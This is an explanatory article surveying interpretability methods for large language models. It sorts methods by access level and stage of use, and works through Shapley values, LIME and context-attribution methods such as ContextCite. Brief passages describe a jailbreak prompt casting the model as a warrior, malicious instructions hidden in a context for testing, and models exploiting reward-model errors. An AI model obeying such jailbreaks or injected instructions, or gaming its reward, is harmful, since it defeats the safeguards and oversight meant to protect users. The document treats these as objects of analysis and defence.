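# Internal and external interpretability methods for large language models in training, fine-tuning and enhancement

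## Language models, training stages and what counts as an explanation

Interpretability research on large language models tries to establish why a model produced a given text and how it will behave on other text. A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write an answer by repeatedly computing these probabilities, picking a next piece and appending it to the text. The rules the program follows come from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, not from a programmer. The engineers who run this process can inspect every one of those numbers and still learn little about why the program answers as it does.

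Researchers have developed a large and rather disorderly collection of methods for interpreting language models. Some methods need access to the model's internal values, while others need only its inputs and outputs, and researchers apply them at different stages of a model's development and use. Comparing them requires knowing what the model's computation consists of and how training shapes it.

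### One prompt through a transformer

Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a convenient example for seeing how it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes it with "Austin".

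The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It looks up a list of numbers (the embedding) for each token and encodes the token's position in the text. Each position then has its own running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with Meta's LLaMA architecture, in which this list is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers.

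Each layer adds two things to the list. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running sum at one position after layer $\ell$. These sums, and the intermediate values that the layers compute along the way, are the model's activations.

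The attention part moves information between positions. It multiplies the numbers at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares each position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the formula for all positions at once:

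$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the number of entries in each query, and softmax makes each row of scores positive and scales it to sum to one. In models that generate text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last token of the prompt, "is", therefore has access to the whole prompt, and the model makes its prediction at that position. Any information the model needs from "Dallas" and "capital" has to reach it through attention.

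The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, operates only on the current position, whereas attention draws on preceding positions (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

After the last layer the program normalises the running sum at the final position ($\mathrm{LN}$ below) and multiplies it by one more matrix, $W_U$. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

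$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Since $h_L$ is a sum, the score for "Austin" is also a sum (ignoring normalisation), with a separate contribution from each component of the model. This lets researchers ask how much a particular component contributed to a particular word's score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the decomposition in detail.

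Activations can carry an intermediate conclusion that the model never writes down. In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found activity that corresponds to Texas, although the word appears nowhere in the text. This activity combined with activity for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin", and a more direct shortcut also raised it. When they suppressed the Texas activity and put in California activity identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". This is a favourable case, since the researchers estimate that their technique gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

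### How training sets the weights

The entries of all those learned matrices are the model's weights. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, and activations are new each time. Training consists of adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. For text prediction Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it as

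$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ is the token that actually came next in the training text $x$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the text continues with "Austin" and the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.8, that token adds about 0.22 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

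The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats on new text. Gradient-based attribution methods use the same calculus to compute, for example, how fast the model's score for "Austin" would change with the embedding of "Dallas", and they derive their attribution scores from such rates.

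Pre-training applies this loss to a very large corpus, mostly web text, and produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

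Those later stages make up fine-tuning, or post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same loss but applies it to example conversations. The loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers, not questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples in 2022, and Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million in 2024.

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, typically a language model refitted to output a single number, learns to score answers so that

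$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that $A$ wins about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has the language model generate answers, scores them with the reward model and shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, pursues the same goal from the comparisons alone, with no separate reward model.

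For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a check of whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. They use this kind of reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. For DeepSeek R1, the best-known early example, reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pre-training the underlying model. Lambert reports that post-training's share of computing has grown a great deal since. Training has also become more complicated. For several 2026 models, developers trained a set of specialist models separately and then trained one final model to match them. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. "Fine-tuning" a current model therefore refers to many rounds of training.

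### The fine-tuning objective

Much of the reinforcement learning in this process maximises a single expression:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ the reward. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over whole answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers generated by $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when $\pi_\theta$ favours answers to which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives little probability. $\beta$ weights the divergence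 against the reward, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Training penalises movement away from the starting model because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. A model that maximises this estimate alone may exploit its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematics that reads well but reaches a wildly wrong answer as signs of this over-optimisation.

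The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

($Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.) If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a single point higher, the better answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. An answer that had zero probability at the start stays at zero whatever its reward, so in this idealised picture fine-tuning reweights what the starting model could already produce. Actual training only approximates this solution. Developers train many reasoning models without the penalty, because a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model and they want the model to explore further from where it began.

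An explanation of the starting model may not hold for the tuned one, and it is less likely to hold if the penalty was weak or absent. Any number can serve as $r$, including the output of an interpretability method, and the model may then learn to exploit that method's errors too.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, distinguish local explanations, which cover one output, from global explanations, which cover the model in general. "The words 'Dallas' and 'capital' mattered most for this answer" is a local explanation. An account of how the model recalls capitals, whatever the prompt, is global, and so is a finding that its medical advice changes with the sex of the patient. Local explanations are usually easier to get, but they do not generalize well to other inputs. Atakishiyev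 and colleagues define a local explanation as a simpler function that matches the model near a single input, so it need not match the model on inputs further away.

"Global" and "mechanistic" explanations differ, although both surveys treat the terms as near synonyms. The Dallas experiment examined the model's mechanism but explained only one prompt. Conversely, a tester who sends ten thousand prompts and tabulates the answers learns something general without looking inside the model.

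An explanation of any scope can be good or bad in several ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness (the explanation reflects the computation that produced the output), plausibility (people find it coherent and understandable) and utility (it helps them achieve their goals). These qualities need not go together.

A language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example in which Claude adds 36 and 59 and gets 95. When asked how, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1, which is correct arithmetic but not how it got the answer. The researchers traced its activations and found that one path estimated the rough size of the result while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined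 into the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them in its activations, with no text to show it how.

The tracing is also incomplete, since it captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Explanations can be more or less faithful, and a more faithful one is not always better for the reader. A printout of Gaperon's running sums after every layer would certainly be faithful, but it would be hard to read because it would contain 131,072 numbers for each token.

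An explanation that is convincing but false is more dangerous than one that makes no sense to people, because they act on it instead of discarding it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a diagnostic system's reasoning without checking it and so treats the patient wrongly. Asking people to rate explanations does not protect against this, because they mostly rate plausibility. Utility is also hard to predict. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations of language tasks ranged from completely unhelpful to very useful.

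How much each quality matters depends on who needs the explanation. Users mainly want to know whether to rely on an answer, and even a faithful explanation doesn't help them if they cannot follow it. In Europe they may also have a legal interest, since Atakishiyev and colleagues trace the idea of a "right to explanation" to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Developers want to find and fix the cause of a fault, and a plausible but false explanation leads them to repair the wrong part. To avoid that, they can tolerate explanations that are messy and technical, and they have access to the weights. Auditors look for bias, privacy leaks and unsafe behaviour in other people's models. They have the most reason to distrust a convincing explanation but often the least access, because most of the global methods that Singh and colleagues review require the weights, and many commercial models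 are available only through a text interface.

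## What makes a method internal or external

Methods also differ in the access they need to the model. An internal method needs the model's activations, gradients or weights. An external method needs only the inputs, the outputs and, at most, the probabilities of the output tokens. Many researchers draw roughly the same distinction between white-box and black-box methods. They disagree about where the boundary lies, partly because they use the same two terms to answer several different questions.

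### The access ladder

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit, developed mainly at IBM Research, that explains a model's answers in terms of the prompt. The paper divides access to a model more finely than the usual black-box and white-box categories. With "truly black-box" access, an investigator sees only text. With "dark-grey-box" access, the investigator also gets logits or probabilities for the output tokens. The paper splits white-box methods into those that use gradients and those that use attention scores, which are one kind of activation. Adding the weights gives five levels of access: text, output probabilities, gradients, activations and weights.

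The prompt about Dallas shows what each level of access adds. With text alone, an investigator can delete "Dallas" and check whether the model still answers "Austin". With output probabilities, they can see whether "Austin" has become less likely even if the answer stays the same. Gradients show how sensitive the score for "Austin" is to "Dallas" without deleting anything. Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of Texas in the model's activations. Someone with the weights can run the model themselves, compute everything available at the lower levels, and alter the model.

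Methods that use output probabilities count as external, like those that use only text, because sampling text can provide mostly the same information, though more slowly. If an interface samples tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities, an investigator can estimate those probabilities by counting how often each token appears. For a token with probability 0.01, ten thousand samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.001. Counting answers doesn't reveal what the middle layers computed to produce them.

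The boundary is not exact, because a model's outputs can reveal some of its internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and hidden dimension $d$, the length of its running list of numbers. The model computes its logits by multiplying the $d$ final activations by the fixed matrix $W_U$, so the logits for any collection of prompts vary in at most $d$ independent directions. An investigator who collected Gaperon's full logits for 5,000 prompts would find no more than 4,096 independent directions and would also have a linearly scrambled copy of the final activations. This is much harder if the interface returns only the few most likely tokens.

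Charnock and colleagues therefore put log-probabilities in a "grey-box" category together with some activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does the same with sampling probabilities. The grouping makes sense for deciding what a company should show an auditor, but it is less useful for interpretability, because one probability for "Austin" and 32 layers of activations are very different kinds of evidence.

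Higher levels of access don't always include all the lower ones. An interface could return either gradients or activations without the other. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) orders methods by the information they use, from black-box through gradients to full white-box, but describes this order as only approximate. Only the weights, together with the code that runs them, provide every other kind of access.

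Whether a method is internal or external depends on what it requires, not on the auditor's contract with the developer, so an investigator can use an internal method without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor runs arbitrary procedures on the model through an interface that prevents copying its parameters.

### What a method sees, explains and changes

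The labels "internal" and "external" often merge three questions: what a method needs access to, what its explanation is about, and where it intervenes. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) separates the first two, recording whether a method needs access to the particular model and whether it explains how inputs lead to outputs, how inputs lead to internal representations, or how internal parts work together.

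Token Highlighter, one of the tools in Wei and colleagues' toolkit, needs gradients but produces an explanation about the prompt. In their example, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) casts the model as a warrior training recruits. The tool scores each sentence of the prompt by how sensitive the likelihood of a given compliant opening to the reply is to that sentence's tokens. The question about causing physical harm scores 0.19, the sentence about the warrior 0.15 and the remaining sentence 0.14. A method that deletes sentences and checks how the reply changes could produce the same kind of list from text alone, so a reader could not tell from the list whether the method had required internal access.

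Whether a perturbation method is internal or external depends on what it perturbs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers use the same few techniques on inputs, training data and model components. They remove a word from the input and look at the output, remove a training example and retrain, or disturb a component and run the model again. All three are perturbation methods, but removing a word requires only a text interface, while disturbing a component requires access to the model's activations.

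Methods that need the same access can also differ in whether they intervene. A probe only reads activations, while steering adds a vector to them. Steering is an internal method even when someone judges the result only from the text, because it requires changing the activations. A successful probe does not show that the property it detects affected the answer, since, as Calderon and Reichart note, a model may encode a property without using it for its predictions. Changing the activation and observing a different answer is better evidence that the property had an effect.

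### Hard cases

Gradient scores for input words are the hardest to classify. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) lists gradient-based methods as model-agnostic, whereas Calderon and Reichart list them as model-specific. Both labels are defensible because the same calculation works on almost any neural network, but nobody can perform it through a text interface. Madsen and colleagues show how the model-agnostic label arises. They do not treat differentiability as a constraint on a method because neural language models are usually differentiable. Gradient scores are internal when methods are classified by the access they require.

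Whether gradient attribution counts as internal affects what people conclude about the value of internal access. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 fine-tuned models, classes it as white-box and found that it was the only class of method that consistently improved predictions of the models' behaviour. The other white-box methods did not reliably beat a baseline that used only samples of behaviour. If gradient attribution were classed as external, the same results would suggest that internal methods offer no reliable improvement over that baseline.

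*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) labels 24 methods as having internal or external access, but its labels are inconsistent. Two of the methods rely on gradients, yet one is labelled external and the other internal. The external one is a saliency method, which scores the tokens of a prompt by the gradients of the output loss. The internal one is Attributive Masking Learning, which finds a small set of input tokens that preserves the model's output. The paper warns that Attributive Masking Learning's dependence on internals limits its use with closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but the same limit applies to the saliency method.

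The table divides self-explanation methods, which train a model to write a justification with its answer, in the same way. WT5 is listed as internal and a few-shot method as external. Both train the model and produce ordinary text, so the different labels can't be explained by access or output.

Perturbed masking is harder to classify. It hides a word from BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, then hides a second word and measures how far BERT's representation of the first one shifts. Palikhe and colleagues label the method internal, although they note that it uses BERT's output and not its intermediate representations. The label is defensible because this output is a list of numbers for each word, in effect the last layer's activations, which a text interface would not return. Most of the table's other entries are unsurprising. Probes and circuit analyses are internal,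 and LIME, which fits a simple model to the responses to altered inputs, is external. Palikhe and colleagues define the access column only by a loose reference to data dependency, so readers have to judge cases like perturbed masking for themselves.

Probes can also seem external because researchers train them separately and their parameters never become part of the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses "external tools" for methods that are not part of the model's design, including ones as different as LIME, sparse autoencoders and causal interventions on components. By access, however, a probe is internal, because it takes activations as its input. The same small classifier would be external if someone trained it on the text of the model's answers. The word "probe" can mislead, because the "behavioural probes" in Madsen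 and colleagues' survey do not use activations.

Chain of thought is output text, so reading it is an external method, though outsiders may need special permission to see it. Charnock and colleagues list the raw chain of thought among the things a company can choose to show evaluators, and they classify it as black-box access. Calderon and Reichart, however, call chain of thought model-specific and intrinsic, because the model generates the explanation during the prediction and relies on it. This is a reasonable point about the text's role in the computation, since the model conditions its later tokens on the earlier ones, but an investigator still needs to see only the text. Even editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from the edited version requires only control over text.

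Training-data attribution, which scores training examples by their contribution to an output, doesn't fit any level of access to the model, because training data is not part of the model. Casper and colleagues put the data "outside the box", along with source code and documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers how to investigate AI systems after an incident, includes training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding it. Sources also define "grey-box" differently. Casper and colleagues use the term for access to some of the model's internals, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and document stores without any internals.

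A classification is clearer if it records separately whether a method needs the training data and classifies the rest of the method in the usual way. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how an output would change if a training example counted for less, are internal. Leave-one-out retraining is external because it compares the outputs of models trained with and without an example. It is infeasible at full scale because each example scored would need another pre-training run, which can take millions of GPU hours. An external method can therefore be infeasible for outsiders and, as in this case, even for the model's developer.

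*From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) describes ROME, a method for editing a model's weights after training. ROME finds the layers that matter for recalling a fact, then rewrites a feed-forward matrix there to correct the fact. Both steps are internal, but only the first explains anything. Model editing also includes methods that leave the original weights unchanged. One of these, SERAC, stores corrections in a memory and uses a second model for the questions they affect, so it could be called external if methods are classified by the access they need to the original model.

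Fine-tuning through a commercial interface is the reverse case. A customer uploads examples, the provider changes the weights, and the customer sees only text. Charnock and colleagues call this grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access. An analysis that only compares the model's answers before and after fine-tuning is external, even though the weights have changed. The provider's software computes gradients during fine-tuning, but the explanation doesn't use them.

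### How surveys divide the field

Most surveys organise interpretability methods by something other than access, though their categories can look closer to the internal–external distinction than they are. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) first divides methods by whether people adapt the model to a task through fine-tuning or through prompting. The fine-tuning category mainly covers models such as BERT, typically with up to a billion parameters, which developers train further on labelled examples. Chat assistants fall under prompting, even though they have been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a method for studying how post-training affects a chatbot would also belong there.

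*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by stage of the model's workflow: the training process, the input tokens, the internals at inference, and the model's own reasoning about its behaviour. This comes closer to sorting by both access and stage, but the stages describe what an explanation is about. Training-data attribution therefore goes under the training process even if a researcher performs it a year after release, and the input-token category includes both methods that need gradients and methods that need only text.

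Luo and Specia divide methods into local and global ones, a division that also does not match the one based on access to a model's internals. Their local category includes both LIME, an external method, and gradient attribution, an internal one. Their global category consists of probing and mechanistic interpretability, which leaves little room for global findings from external tests.

*Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a survey organised by use. Seven of its ten strategies use explanations to improve language models and other AI systems, and the other three use language models to improve explanations. Two of the ten are for "LLM enhancement", one using chain-of-thought prompting and similar techniques and the other adding outside knowledge to the prompt. This organisation helps users choose a method for a job, but they still have to check separately whether the method works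 with the access they have.

Gao and colleagues distinguish post-hoc methods, which analyse a trained model, from intrinsic ones, which build interpretability into it. Their test is whether the interpretable parts are in the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A concept bottleneck meets this test if the model must make its prediction through a set of named concepts. Some newer designs preserve performance by adding a side channel that lets other information bypass the bottleneck. Gao and colleagues still call these designs intrinsic, but acknowledge that they make the distinction less clear. Whether a method is intrinsic is a separate question from whether it is internal. A sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model is internal and post-hoc, while chain of thought is external and, by Calderon and Reichart's definition, intrinsic.

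Access should be considered separately because it limits which methods people can use. Calderon and Reichart had a language model classify about 2,000 interpretability papers and found that researchers outside natural language processing rarely use explanations of internal components. These researchers favour SHAP and LIME, which Calderon and Reichart suggest is probably because the software is easy to apply. The finding predates the most recent models, but it suggests that a survey weighted towards circuits and activations may describe methods that most users of explanations never use.

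### Access by stage of use

The table groups methods by access and by the stage at which they are used, which gives six cells. The first row includes comparisons of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The table also includes B-cos language models, which Gao and colleagues describe as pretrained models modified and fine-tuned so that their computations yield more faithful explanations. CELL, from Wei and colleagues' toolkit, searches for small changes to a prompt that would produce a contrasting answer.

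| Stage of use | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Asking successive checkpoints the same questions; leave-one-out retraining | Probing activations at successive checkpoints; influence functions |
| Fine-tuning | Comparing answers before and after; training a model to justify its answers (WT5) | Comparing activations before and after; B-cos conversion |
| Enhancement | Rewriting a prompt after using CELL; chain-of-thought prompting | Steering; ROME |

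The cells contain uses of methods, and many methods could appear in several rows. For example, a researcher can train a probe on a partly trained base model, on a chatbot before and after preference training, or on a finished model whose behaviour they hope to steer. Probing requires the same access to the model in all three cases.

The boundary between fine-tuning and enhancement is the least clear. ROME and a short round of fine-tuning both change the weights of a working model. ROME counts as enhancement because it uses an explanation of the model to choose where to make a small change, whereas fine-tuning usually follows the gradient and adjusts whatever lowers the loss. A developer who uses training-data attribution to find harmful examples, removes them and fine-tunes again combines the two. It is also not always clear when a model is finished, because current models go through many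 rounds of post-training.

What counts as external access is also less clear in the fine-tuning row. Training a model to justify its answers requires updating its weights, which may be why Palikhe and colleagues call WT5 internal. WT5 still belongs on the external side of the grid because a user gets the explanation by reading text.

Some techniques in the external enhancement cell may not explain the model at all. Chain-of-thought prompting and retrieved documents can improve an answer without showing how the model arrived at it. Rewriting a prompt after using CELL to find which words change the answer is a clearer example of using an explanation.

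A probe is an internal method. In fine-tuning, a developer can compare the probe's scores before and after training, or include the score in the reward. If the score is part of the reward, a better score is no longer independent evidence that the model's behaviour has improved.

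## Explaining outputs by changing the input

An investigator who cannot see inside a model can still alter the prompt, run the model again and record how the output changes. The simplest version, leave-one-out, deletes one word, sentence or document and keeps everything else. The resulting drop in the model's score for the original answer is the deleted part's attribution. Testing every part of a prompt with $n$ parts needs $n$ extra runs.

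Leave-one-out can count the effect of a phrase twice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model judges whether a film review is positive, and the review contains the words "not" and "good". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 with neither word, 0.9 with only "good", 0.4 with only "not" and 0.1 with both. Deleting "good" from the full review raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets a score of −0.3. Deleting "not" raises it to 0.9, so "not" gets a score of −0.8. Each score correctly describes the effect of deleting that one word, but the scores add up to −1.1, while the two words together lowered the probability by only 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. Deleting either word breaks up the phrase "not good", so both scores include the phrase's effect.

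### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a model, researchers treat the words as players and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when the text contains only the words in the set $S$. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

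where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words. The bracket is the effect of adding word $i$ to a text that already contains $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages a word's effect over every order in which someone could put the text together.

Two words can be added in only two orders. "Good" raises the output by 0.4 if it comes first (0.5 to 0.9) and lowers it by 0.3 if it comes after "not" (0.4 to 0.1), for an average of +0.05. "Not" lowers the output by 0.1 if it comes first (0.5 to 0.4) and by 0.8 if it comes after "good" (0.9 to 0.1), for an average of −0.45. The two averages sum to −0.40, which is the total change from 0.5 to 0.1.

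*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which of Shapley's conditions hold for language models. Under these conditions, the scores should add up to the total change, parts with identical effects should get equal scores, and a part that never changes anything should get zero. Leave-one-out meets the last two conditions but fails the first.

Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. If two documents in a prompt state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, deleting one doesn't change the answer, so both score zero. Shapley values give each document half the credit. Documents retrieved for the same question often overlap in this way. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the two methods for choosing which passages to keep in a prompt, and found leave-one-out reasonable when computation was limited but worse than Shapley values when accuracy mattered more.

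Shapley values can also mislead. A reader who sees +0.05 for "good" might conclude that the word hardly mattered, even though deleting it would quadruple the probability of "positive". Leave-one-out is better for measuring the effect of a single deletion, while Shapley values are better for dividing the whole change among the words.

### LIME's linear model

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, predate chatbots built on large language models. Researchers first used them on classifiers, where the number to explain is the probability of a label. Palikhe and colleagues describe uses with BERT-type models, including LIME for detecting fake news and a SHAP variant, TransSHAP, for judging the sentiment of tweets. Users found TransSHAP's displays better in some respects but slightly preferred LIME overall.

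LIME deletes many random combinations of words, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear model to the results. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, write the fit as follows (slightly simplified):

$$\xi = \arg\min_w \sum_{i} \pi(z^{(i)})\,\big(w^\top z^{(i)} - S(x^{(i)})\big)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

Here $z^{(i)}$ has a 1 for each part that altered text $i$ keeps and a 0 for each part it loses, and $S(x^{(i)})$ is the model's score for that text. The function $\pi$ sets how much each altered text counts, and $R$ penalises complicated fits. The fitted weights $\xi$ are the attribution scores.

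For the film review, fitting LIME's linear model with a constant term, no penalty and equal weight on all four texts gives +0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not". These match the Shapley values, though LIME and Shapley values generally differ when there are more than two words. The fitted model misses all four probabilities by 0.175, because no linear model can represent "not" reversing the effect of "good". If LIME ignored the text with neither word, it would fit the other three exactly and return the leave-one-out scores, −0.3 and −0.8, but it would predict a probability of 1.2 for the ignored text. LIME's explanations therefore depend on which altered texts it samples and how it weights them, and users seldom see either choice.

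### Turning a written answer into a number

All of these methods need a number to attribute, and a chatbot returns text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the word "scalarizer" for any function that turns the text into a number. If the interface provides probabilities, the investigator can keep the original answer $y$ fixed and compute how likely it is under an altered prompt $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

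This is the average log-probability of the answer's $\ell$ tokens. The model doesn't generate any new text. A sentence gets a high score if deleting it makes the original answer much less likely.

When only the model's text output is available, the model writes a new answer to each altered prompt, and a second program measures how similar that answer is to the original. The program may compare embeddings of the two answers or estimate whether one follows logically from the other. The attribution scores therefore depend on this program as well as on the model. For example, if it rates two opposite instructions as similar because they share most of their words, it will miss the change.

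Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that explanations based on log-probabilities did well on every measure of change used to evaluate them. When only text was available, explanations based on BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, came closest to matching them. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company rated the BERTScore explanations as more faithful than the log-probability ones. The survey measured only how faithful the explanations seemed, as the researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't overturn the automated result.

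### Attributing an answer to passages in its context

Models often answer from documents in the prompt, and a user may want to know which passages led to a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the passages that caused the model to make the statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a contributive method should identify that sentence, while a corroborative one may find nothing. The citations in chatbot answers are mostly meant to be corroborative.

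ContextCite adapts LIME's approach to this problem. It splits the context into sentences, keeps or removes each one with equal probability, and computes the probability $p$ of the original statement. It converts this to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a number between 0 and 1. It then fits a linear model with a LASSO penalty, which sets most weights to zero. Few runs are enough because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite used 32 runs, while leave-one-out would need 98.

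The researchers tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) and news summaries. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote the answers. In one test the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. In the other they removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient scores and a measure of semantic similarity. Separately, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

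Both main tests measure the effect of removing text, which is what ContextCite learns to predict. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite with three other methods on a wider set of measures. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with less computation, for example by running a smaller model in place of the one under study. TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages. TokenShapley is an internal method because it uses the model's hidden states.

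The researchers built 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. They fine-tuned each model on the collection that had supplied three of the six, so that its weights contained some of the knowledge in the prompt. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The first two columns are rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of removal. The third combines how much of the context's benefit the top passage provides alone with how much disappears without it. The last is the agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means identical.

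| Method | Removal effects, TyDi QA | Removal effects, HotpotQA | Top passage needed for a correct answer | Agreement after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

ContextCite predicted the effects of removing text best, but TracLLM was better at finding the passage that the model needed to answer correctly. No method could detect whether a passage's content was also in the model's weights. The best method was correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

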